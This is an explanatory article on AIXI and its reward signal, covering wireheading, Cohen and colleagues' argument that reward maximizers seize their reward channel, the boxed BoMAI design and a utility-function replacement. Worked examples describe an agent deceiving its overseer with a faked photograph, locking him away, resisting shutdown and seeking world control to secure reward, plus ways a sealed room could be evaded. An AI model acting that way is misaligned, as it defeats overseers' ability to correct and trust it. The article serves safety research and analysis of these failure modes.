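# Replacing the Reward Signal of the AIXI Agent with a Utility Function over Possible Futures

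## What is AIXI, and what does its reward signal do?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could run as a program. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The agent starts out not knowing its environment. At every step it acts, receives data and a numerical reward, and then chooses its next action to maximize the total reward it expects.

AIXI maximizes its reward, so it may find ways to raise the reward that have nothing to do with the task its designers had in mind. One proposed remedy replaces the reward with a utility function over possible futures, a fixed rule that assigns a value to each complete sequence of actions and data. Both this weakness and the remedy depend on where the reward appears in AIXI's formula.

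### Actions, percepts and environments

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. In standard AIXI, the percept consists of an observation $o_t$, which might be a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, which is a number from a bounded range. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, is the history $h$. The agent has no other information about the world.

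*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (idealized computers with unlimited memory) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape.

An environment is therefore a program $q$ that takes the actions so far as input and outputs the percepts so far. A chess opponent or a factory can be an environment, provided that some program could simulate it. AIXI makes no stronger assumption about the world. In particular, the environment can react to something the agent did a million steps ago, because the program receives the whole sequence of actions.

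### The universal prior

The agent does not know which program it faces, so it starts with a belief about all of them, called the universal prior $\xi$. Ray Solomonoff proposed the original version in 1964 for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence, and Hutter extended it to cases where the agent's actions influence what comes next. Given a universal Turing machine $U$, which can run any program, the prior assigns a program $q$ of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

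This rule works like writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which produces a particular 3-bit program with probability 1/8 and a particular 5-bit program with probability 1/32. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones, though no program starts at zero.

Learning consists of striking out the programs that contradict the history. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32. Dividing each weight by this total gives the posterior probabilities:

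$$\frac{1/8}{5/32}=0.8,\qquad \frac{1/32}{5/32}=0.2.$$

If the next percept matches only the 5-bit program's output, it rules out the 3-bit program and raises the 5-bit program's probability to 1.

The same idea covers environments that involve chance. Let $\nu$ stand for an environment that assigns probabilities to percepts, and let $w(\nu)$ be its prior weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the definition in its current notation:

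$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent chooses. To update, the agent now multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percepts received, then rescales the weights. If an environment assigned them probability 1/2, its weight is halved before rescaling.

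*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presents a bound on the error in $\xi$'s predictions for any computable true environment $\mu$. The expected squared differences between these predictions and the true probabilities, added up over all steps, never exceed $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 693 over an unlimited lifetime, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero. Hutter points out that this convergence holds only for the actions the agent really takes, so its beliefs about actions it has never tried can stay wrong.

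The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of $U$, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a perverse prior can keep AIXI from ever acting well. Some programs also stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. This shortfall, called the semimeasure loss, matters only once a utility function has to score histories that end early.

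### The formula

With the prior in place, the whole agent fits on one line. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}$ adds up the weights of all programs that output exactly the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$. The steps before $t$ have already happened, so only programs that fit the real past survive. The steps from $t$ onwards are one imagined future, and the sum measures how plausible it is.
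- $[r_t+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total of the rewards contained in the percepts of that imagined future.
- Each $\sum_e$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, in proportion to their plausibility. (For a true average one would divide by the total weight of the surviving programs. Hutter leaves the division out because it changes every action's score by the same factor.)
- Each $\max_a$ stands for the assumption that the agent will pick the best action at that later step, given what it will have seen by then.
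- $\arg\max_{a_t}$ returns the present action with the highest score.

This alternation of maximizing and averaging is called expectimax. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is inside the sum over $e_t$, so the plan can specify a different next action for each possible percept.

To see what the branching achieves, suppose the agent has a left and a right button, and its environment is one of the two programs above. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives 0 if the 3-bit program is the true environment and 4 if the 5-bit program is. Looking one step ahead, the agent expects 1 from left and $0.8\cdot 0+0.2\cdot 4=0.8$ from right, so it presses left.

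If the agent looks two steps ahead, it presses right instead. Pressing left first reveals nothing, because both programs predict the same percept, and the best total is then 2. Pressing right first reveals which program is true. With probability 0.8 the agent gets 0 and then switches to left for 1, and with probability 0.2 it gets 4 and then 4 again, so the expected total is $0.8\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 8=2.4$. The agent explores without a separate rule telling it to. Veness and colleagues note that in Bayesian planning generally, gathering information is the best action whenever the knowledge is worth more reward than the agent gives up to get it.

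The example also shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the horizon $m$, the last step whose reward counts. Hutter calls the choice of $m$ the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If the environment is a series of chess games and the agent is rewarded only for winning, an agent that looks just one move ahead will play very badly. A fixed $m$ is fine when the designer knows how long the agent will run. Otherwise the designer can discount, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$ that shrinks over time so that the total stays finite, or can let the horizon grow with the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people who are $k$ years old usually do not plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years.

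Making the horizon infinite does not work in general. In Hutter's counterexample, an agent may take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and it receives reward 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and then rest for 100. If it lives forever, one more day of work always allows a longer holiday, so it keeps working and never receives any reward.

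### The reward is a number in the percept

The reward appears in the formula only in the square bracket, as a number the agent reads from the percept. The formula has no symbol for the task, the person or machine that issues the reward, or the reward's purpose. A reward of 1 could come from a teacher who has looked at a clean floor, a dust meter, or a loose cable that happens to carry the right voltage. The formula returns the same action in each case if the programs, the history and the horizon are the same.

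The reward signal's meaning comes from outside AIXI. Hutter divides the percept into observation and reward because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. This is how people intend to use the reward channel, but it is not part of the mathematics. *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch's forum post on replacing AIXI's rewards, describes AIXI as maximizing the height of bars on a screen, without any way to connect the bars to a pattern in the environment.

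It might seem that experience would supply the missing connection. Consider two environment programs, one in which the reward follows from the clean floor and one in which it follows from the teacher pressing a button. As long as the teacher presses the button exactly when the floor is clean, both fit the history. An abstract by Cohen and others would be one place to look for the general claim, and *Advanced Artificial Agents* states it for an idealized agent:

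 no observation can refute the hypothesis that what satisfied the designers was the sending of the reward itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, this ambiguity is the starting point of an argument that such an agent will try to take control of its reward.

A percept does not have to include a reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as an observation and "(possibly)" a reward. They consider it a limitation that AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. If $r_t$ were removed, the cycle, the history and the prior would remain, and only the expression in square brackets would need to be replaced.

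### What AIXI idealizes

AIXI is uncomputable because evaluating the inner sum requires the outputs of infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next percept. Hutter constructed a bounded variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and computation time $t$ per step. It needs time on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, and the factor $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ for 100-bit programs.

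AIXI is also separate from its environment. The environment cannot access the agent's work tape, so no action can change the agent's code and no accident can damage it. Heinisch calls the framework dualistic for this reason and links the separation to AIXI's uncomputability, since an uncomputable agent cannot be part of an environment that is a computable program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that agents in the traditional models do not need to reason about themselves or their internal parts. A real machine is part of its environment, so a robot does need to reason about its own processor, which its gripper might damage.

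The boundary between the agent and its environment separates the agent's code from everything else, so whatever produces the reward is part of the environment, inside the program $q$. This includes a teacher, a button or a reward-computing chip, which the agent's actions may influence like any other part of the environment.

Nobody can build AIXI, but theorists study it for several reasons. Hutter wanted to consider how much an agent can learn from limited experience separately from how much computation this takes. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to decision-theoretic principles such as minimax, which define the best behaviour when computation is unlimited and so guide the design of practical algorithms. They built such an algorithm by replacing the full search with random sampling and the class of all programs with a smaller class of models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the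 upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, since no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

Idealizing the agent also makes problems with its reward signal easier to identify. When an ordinary learning system does something its designers dislike, the cause may be poor training or too little computing power. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so its misbehaviour is stronger evidence of a flaw in its objective, although a bad prior or too little experience can still mislead it.

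### Wireheading and its two kinds

This misbehaviour is usually called wireheading. The term goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. The rats pressed it compulsively and neglected to eat and sleep. The term refers to two different things when applied to artificial agents.

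One way an agent can get a higher score is to tamper with the evaluator, meaning the person, device or code that issues the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. An agent could also interfere with the feedback that people use to train a reward function, or with the wire that carries the finished score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a notation for the last case. A principal looks at the state of the world $s$ and emits an inner reward $\check r=u(s)$, but the agent receives $r=d_s(\check r)$. If the agent has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the principal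 emitted.

The other is tampering with the observations, where the agent leaves the evaluator alone and falsifies the data on which the score depends. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. They also describe a small grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its field of view. The code that counts diamonds still works correctly, but the agent scores highest by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

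Neither kind includes gaming a badly chosen goal. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) cites a program for a boat-race game that circled one spot to collect a stray reward and never headed for the finish line. The score and the data were genuine, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Usage varies, and the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the reward signal and has separate names for the rest.

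The distinction matters because changing the objective can remove the agent's motive for one kind of tampering and create a motive for the other. Standard AIXI receives its reward directly in the percept. Using causal diagrams, Majha and colleagues find that when no arrow leads from the observation to the reward, the agent gains by corrupting the reward signal and has no reason to corrupt the observation. When the score is a function of the observations, that arrow exists, and the agent has a motive to fake what its sensors report.

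## Why would a reward-maximizing agent manipulate whoever gives the reward?

In 2012, Heinisch explained what is wrong with rewards using an example in which Bob pushes a button to reward AIXI whenever he is pleased with its work. A sufficiently smart AIXI will notice that it can get the reward without pleasing Bob, by threatening him, deceiving him, or getting someone else to take his place.

### Serving Bob or deceiving him

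Let each push be worth 1, and let the job be cleaning Bob's floor. If the agent cleans the floor, Bob pushes the button with probability 0.8, since he sometimes fails to notice the work. If the agent sweeps the dirt under the carpet and shows Bob a photograph of a spotless floor, he pushes it with probability 0.95. (These numbers are invented, and only their order matters.) The expected rewards are

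$$0.8\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 0=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\cdot 1+0.05\cdot 0=0.95,$$

so AIXI deceives Bob. Nothing in the calculation stands for the state of the floor. Bob pushes the button because of what he believes, and in this example the belief is easier to produce than the clean floor.

Deception may need some preparation. Suppose the agent has to spend 10 steps without reward before it can fool Bob. Over a horizon of $m$ steps, honest work earns $0.8m$ and deception earns $0.95(m-10)$. Deception first earns more at $m=64$, with 51.3 compared to 51.2 for honest work, so the agent cleans the floor if its horizon is 63 steps or shorter and deceives Bob if it is longer.

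Bob can respond by checking under the carpet. If this lowers the success rate of deception to 0.7, AIXI goes back to cleaning, but only because cleaning again has the highest expected reward. To keep the agent honest, Bob must make honest work yield more expected reward than every other available plan, including plans he hasn't thought of.

The 0.95 is the agent's estimate of how Bob will react to a photograph he has not yet seen. An agent that has always been honest may misjudge its chances, since AIXI's beliefs about untried actions can stay wrong. This gives Bob little protection, because the agent could as easily overestimate its chances as underestimate them, and it will try the photograph if it expects to learn enough from the result.

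Replacing Bob with a machine does not solve the problem either. Heinisch notes that if a box computes the reward and displays it on a screen, the agent might reprogram the box or influence it indirectly. She adds that one probably would not even blame the agent, since people try to game the system all the time. An agent with the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau describe in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* could rewrite its own inputs, so it would not need to touch the machine.

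### Ranking futures by their rewards alone

Daniel Dewey made the general argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011), to which Heinisch refers her readers. AIXI ranks possible futures only by the total reward $R(h)=r_1+\cdots+r_m$ in the history $h$, so it ranks two futures with the same total equally, whatever else happens in them. It uses observations to predict futures but not to rank them.

In one possible future, the camera shows a clean floor every day and the rewards add up to 95. In another, the camera shows Bob locked in a cupboard while a stranger presses the button, and the rewards add up to 96. The agent has all of this information, but it ranks futures only by total reward, so it chooses the second future. Dewey proposed ranking futures with a utility function that can use the whole history instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made an earlier version of the criticism on SL4, a mailing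 list about advanced AI.

In practice, designers can get a weak agent to complete a task by giving it high reward only when the task is done. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the hope behind this method, which is that an agent that learns to get as much reward as possible must then learn to complete the task. The method fails for an agent that can take over the supply of reward, because that agent can get the reward without completing the task.

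If a probabilistic Turing machine could simulate the world, AIXI's class of environments contains the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI will find and execute it.

An agent with a long horizon could have reason to take over the world just to control one key, because it stands to lose a great deal of reward if Bob falls ill, loses patience or unplugs the computer. Suppose a plan raises the chance of a push from 0.95 to 0.999 at each of the next 1,000 steps. The plan adds 49 pushes on average, so AIXI will give up as many as 49 to carry it out. Stephen Omohundro had argued more broadly that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, which Cohen and colleagues describe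 as a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals.

### The box and the camera

The argument so far assumes AIXI will conclude that the key, not Bob's satisfaction, is what matters, although its past rewards fit both explanations. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne address this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen also discussed the argument at length on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

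The argument begins with a case that is as easy for the designers as possible. They have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. They don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing and only need to get the number to the agent. They point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

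The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and Cohen compares two hypotheses. Under the distal (far from the agent) hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. The designers want the agent to believe the distal hypothesis, because it will then maximize its reward by making the world better.

If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, the two numbers have always been equal, so past data cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose only these two hypotheses remain and the program for the proximal one is 3 bits longer. Its weight is then an eighth of the other's, so the distal hypothesis has probability 8/9 and the proximal one 1/9. Each new reward multiplies both weights by the same factor, so these probabilities are unchanged after a million more steps.

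An experiment can decide it. The agent writes a 1 on a sheet of paper and holds it in front of the camera. If the distal hypothesis is right, the reward stays at whatever the box displays, say 0.6. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the reward jumps to 1. Suppose that the experiment costs the agent 2 units of reward in lost time and that $m$ steps remain. With probability 1/9 the agent discovers how to get 0.4 more at every step, so the experiment pays if

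$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 0.4\cdot m>2,$$

which is the case when more than 45 steps remain. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 44.

The reward arrives through the camera, so the reward jumps to 1 and the agent drops the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent has no reason to improve the world except where doing so helps it control what the camera records.

A sheet of paper wouldn't protect the agent's reward for long, since the designers would take it away and switch the machine off. Cohen expects a capable agent with a long horizon to secure its reward against all interference, if it can. When his interviewer suggested that the agent could just seal off its surroundings so that nobody could remove the paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that maximizes only reward will use any spare energy to cut its chance of losing that reward from one in a million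 to one in ten million. People want some of that energy too, for example to grow food. In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and his coauthors conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

One interviewer proposed that the designers teach the agent the difference by covering the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the signal for "does not count" has to reach the agent too, perhaps through a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", and it fits the data as well as before.

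The proximal program has become slightly more complicated, though, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough such exceptions would make the agent ignore it. The example is somewhat encouraging. With 1,000 steps left, the experiment is no longer worthwhile once the proximal program is 8 bits longer than the distal one, and with a million steps left, 18 bits are enough. But nobody knows how to control these lengths in a realistic world model, and a cleverer agent may find an experiment that sacrifices less reward.

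### Six assumptions, and which of them AIXI meets

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, some about the agent and others about its situation. AIXI's definition can settle only the ones about the agent.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.* AIXI meets this by definition, since it considers every computable environment.
2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.* AIXI meets this by definition too, because expectimax explores whenever exploring raises the expected total.
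3. *It does not consider the proximal hypothesis far less plausible from the start.* This depends on the environment and on the choice of universal machine. Cohen's counterexample is an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth and a computer on which the game is running. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers anyway can represent the proximal hypothesis at little additional cost.
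4. *Experiments are cheap.* Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent can usually find a cheap one. For AIXI the answer also depends on the horizon, since the same experiment uses up a larger share of a short future.
5. *Some sequence of actions would give the agent control over its reward.* This is a fact about the world and the agent's means of acting on it. An AIXI that could do nothing but move chess pieces might have no such sequence.
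6. *A far more capable agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it can win.* AIXI comes close to meeting this by definition, since it is optimal on average over all environments, though it could still lose in ours.

AIXI is by definition curious and able to plan, but it can influence the source of its reward only if the environment makes such an action available. Otherwise, it will do the task it was given.

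Cohen doubts that having other agents guard the first one would remove its opportunity to manipulate whoever gives the reward, because the guards are reward maximizers too. A more capable agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever, and they have no reason to refuse.

### Do trained systems want reward?

Alex Turner's post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) questions whether any of this applies to trained systems. Turner argues that reward can determine how a system changes in training without becoming the system's goal. The interviewer on Hear This Idea explained the objection by comparing training to breeding dogs, rather than to the usual picture of giving a dog treats until it wants more treats. If a breeder takes ten puppies from a litter, breeds from the one that does best at some task, and repeats this for many generations, the resulting dogs will be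 good at the task, though none of them has ever known that there was a competition.

Cohen gave two answers. The first described an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It cannot know in advance what counts as success in the next game, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should do. Whatever it treats this way is its reward in Cohen's sense, and the agent can interfere with it. The second answer was that a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximizing reward unless it is trying to maximize reward.

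Cohen accepted that training could produce an agent that just wants to win at chess. He described such an agent as having an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about its reward, which breaks the assumption that the hypotheses are comparably plausible. Much of the disagreement is then about how often training will produce such a bias. The interviewer also pointed out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet they mostly care about other things. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can only test a policy on real lives, which is why it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also test policies on imagined situations. This is a prediction about future algorithms, and Cohen cited no experiment in the interview to support it.

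None of this affects AIXI, because Hutter wrote the sum of future rewards into the agent's formula, so its goal does not depend on training. But because of Turner's objection, anyone who wants to apply the result to a trained system has to show that the system plans for reward, or for some observation that plays the same role.

### BoMAI: keeping the reward and closing the room

The designers could also keep the reward and try to make seizing it useless. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, do this with an agent named BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

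BoMAI acts in episodes of $m$ steps. At step $j$ of episode $i$, it maximizes

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right],$$

which is the reward that it expects during the rest of this episode if it follows the policy $\pi$ and the model $\nu$ of the world is correct. Rewards in later episodes do not count. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives 0 for every step that was left.

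Suppose Bob is in this room. A plan to have a stranger replace him, or to take over the world and hold down his key, requires something to happen outside. The agent can't make anything happen there until Bob leaves, and by then the rewards it was trying to maximize are final, so the plan can't increase their total. BoMAI can still use every earlier episode to improve its model of the world, because how far ahead an agent counts rewards doesn't limit how much it learns from its past.

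The agent must not be able to extend its short horizon. In the interview, Cohen considered an agent that counts rewards until a clock marks the end of the hour. This agent could get more reward by breaking the clock, so its designers should consider how long it would need to do that, as well as how long it would need to conquer the world.

A version of the camera problem also arises inside the room. The operator types a reward and the computer stores it in memory, so "the reward is what the operator types" and "the reward is what the memory cell contains" both fit every past episode. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later tamper with the memory cell. The sealed room makes this plan useless only if the agent has the right kind of world model.

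Cohen and colleagues try to ensure this through the prior. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so models of the wrong kind only need to be made less probable. Each model is a Turing machine with unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and simulate events there afterwards, when its memory is unlimited. But if outside events are to affect the current episode's rewards, the model has to simulate them during the episode, which takes more cells. Needing 10 more cells makes a model's prior weight about 1,000 times smaller with $\beta=1/2$ and ten billion times smaller with $\beta=1/10$.

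They call a model benign if the thing it treats as reward does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room. Their main safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\left[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\right]=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model that BoMAI uses in episode $i$. In words, the designers can choose a memory penalty so severe that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, BoMAI will at some point start using only benign models and never go back.

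The proof is by contradiction. BoMAI's model eventually predicts the outcomes of BoMAI's own policy almost perfectly, and with a severe enough penalty, it very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. By assumption, any model that predicts this well but isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Such a model would have to use both more memory and no more memory than the true model, so BoMAI cannot keep choosing it.

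The theorem depends mostly on this Space Requirements Assumption. The reasoning behind it is that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. The evidence comes from agents that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Their memory use increased with the size of the environment. The paper calls this a proof of concept, and it is fairly far from the claim the theorem needs, which is about nearly perfect models of one particular room. The theorem also requires that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Meeting the first of these requirements takes a class of models so large that nobody could run the agent.

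A sealed agent must still learn to be useful, so BoMAI has a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them. The probability of handing over is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls towards zero. BoMAI's expected reward per episode provably becomes at least as high as the mentor's eventually, apart from differences that shrink to zero.

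Both results describe the long run. For the early episodes, when BoMAI's model may still be wrong, the paper gives only an informal argument that the agent will quickly learn it gets no more reward once the door opens, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The paper also considers whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. According to the paper, the threat would not be very credible, because the agent can only act outside through the operator, who could just do nothing when he leaves.

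BoMAI would still mislead Bob, just as AIXI does, if an honest answer earned his approval with probability 0.8 and a misleading one with probability 0.95. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" accepts that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize a correct answer. The paper does not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the error later and send in better-informed operators who ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. However, BoMAI would also choose its answers to those operators to maximize the reward they enter.

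## How does a utility function over futures replace the reward?

To take the reward out of AIXI, Heinisch changes one term of the formula. The square bracket used to hold the sum of the rewards. It now holds $U(h)$, the number that a fixed function $U$ assigns to the complete history $h=a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m$. Since $U$ now stands for utility, let $T$ be the universal Turing machine. AIXI's formula is then

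$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

and Heinisch's is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\big]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The prior and the expectimax search don't change. The agent still explores when the information is worth more than what it gives up by exploring, but it now measures both in units of $U$.

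Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, writes out both formulas and notes that the utility function $U$ has a larger input than the reward function. AIXI reads each reward from a single percept, whereas $U$ takes the whole sequence of actions and percepts. $U$ can therefore depend on the order of events, for example by giving 1 to a future in which a robot asks before entering a room and 0 to a future in which it asks afterwards.

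$U$ doesn't need an upper limit either. AIXI's rewards always have one, because they are part of the percept and AIXI allows only finitely many percepts. Heinisch points out that expected utility stays finite even for an unbounded $U$, provided the set of percepts is finite. When a reader asked whether AIXI's optimality properties still hold after the change, Heinisch was quite sure that Pareto optimality does (no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one), but she had not written down a proof.

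### Hay's effects and Dewey's observations

The idea is older than Heinisch's post. In *Optimal Agents*, Hay (2005) describes AI as making things that achieve what we want, and expresses what we want as a utility function over "effects", such as the temperature of a room over time or the state of the universe for the next $T$ years.

His toy example is a robot that looks for pets. Finding a turtle has utility 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One plan finds a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is $6-4=2$. Another finds a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15 and a spider with probability 0.05, so its expected utility is $4-0.5=3.5$. The robot therefore chooses the second plan, even though a turtle has a higher utility than a cat.

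Hay's agent searches the same kind of tree as AIXI. Each branch ends in a complete history $h$, and the agent gives that history the value

$$U(h)=\sum_z u(z)\,P(z\mid h),$$

where $z$ is an effect, $u(z)$ is its utility, and $P(z\mid h)$ is how probable the effect is given everything in the record. The number $U(h)$ therefore combines a judgement about what is good with an inference about what happened. For a thermostat with a perfect thermometer the inference is trivial, because the record contains the temperatures. Hay scores them by the negative sum of squared deviations from the set temperature, so a room set to 20 degrees that measures 18, 20 and 21 scores $-(4+0+1)=-5$.

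*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) builds on Hay's work and calls the resulting agent an observation-utility maximizer. The agent takes the action with the highest expected $U(h)$, where $U$ is a fixed function of the history $h$. Dewey did not specify the probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs. Heinisch's agent is the version that uses AIXI's distribution.

### Scoring Bob's floor again

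When the agent maximized reward, it preferred sweeping Bob's dirt under the carpet and showing him a photograph (expected reward 0.95) to cleaning his floor (0.8). We now replace the reward with a utility function $U$, where $U(h)=1$ if the camera record in $h$ shows all the dirt going into the bin, and $U(h)=0$ otherwise. We assume the camera is about as reliable as Bob, so that when the agent puts the dirt in the bin, the camera records it with probability 0.8.

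| Plan | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hide the dirt and show Bob a photograph | 0.95 | 0 |

The photograph would still get Bob to push the button 95 times out of 100. But the record of that future shows dirt going under a carpet, so the agent assigns it a utility of 0 and cleans the floor instead.

The agent may still receive Bob's button pushes as part of its percepts and predict them very well. But two histories that differ only in how often Bob pushed have the same $U$, even though their reward sums differ. A push can now affect the agent's choice only by changing what happens to the dirt or by giving the agent information about it. The agent therefore no longer gains anything by locking Bob in a cupboard and having a stranger hold down the button.

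### Who computes the score

AIXI has to predict its score, because the reward comes from inside the environment program $q$. Heinisch's agent has to predict only the percepts, and then it computes the score itself with a rule that its designers wrote into it. It can be uncertain about what will happen but not about how good a given history would be. (A value learner gives up this second kind of certainty.)

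One commenter on Heinisch's post thought that replacing the reward with a utility function made no difference. The commenter argued that any physical machine has to compute its measure of success somewhere, whether we call it a reward or a utility, and that a clever enough machine will alter that measure.

The commenter's argument is wrong for the agent in the formula. If the agent considers replacing $U$ with a function that gives every history a million and then sitting still forever, it evaluates that future with its current $U$. The history of that future shows dirt on the floor, so it scores 0. Only the replacement function would output a million, and the agent doesn't use that function to make its current decision. The argument would work against a different design, in which the agent ranks futures by the output it expects its evaluator to produce.

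Programmers can easily lose this distinction when they write the agent's code. Everitt (2016) concludes in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Heinisch's formula uses the current utility function by construction, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself, because it leaves the agent's own code outside the environment.

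### Reward as a special case

Every reward maximizer with a fixed last step $m$ is also a utility maximizer. To prove it, let

$$U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)=r_1+\cdots+r_m,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward contained in $e_i$. At step $t$, split this sum into the rewards the agent has already received, $C=r_1+\cdots+r_{t-1}$, and the rewards still to come. The past is the same in every future that the agent considers, so $C$ is a constant. If the probabilities of these futures add up to one, every action's expected utility is $C$ plus the expected future reward that AIXI would have calculated. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which one is highest, so both agents act alike.

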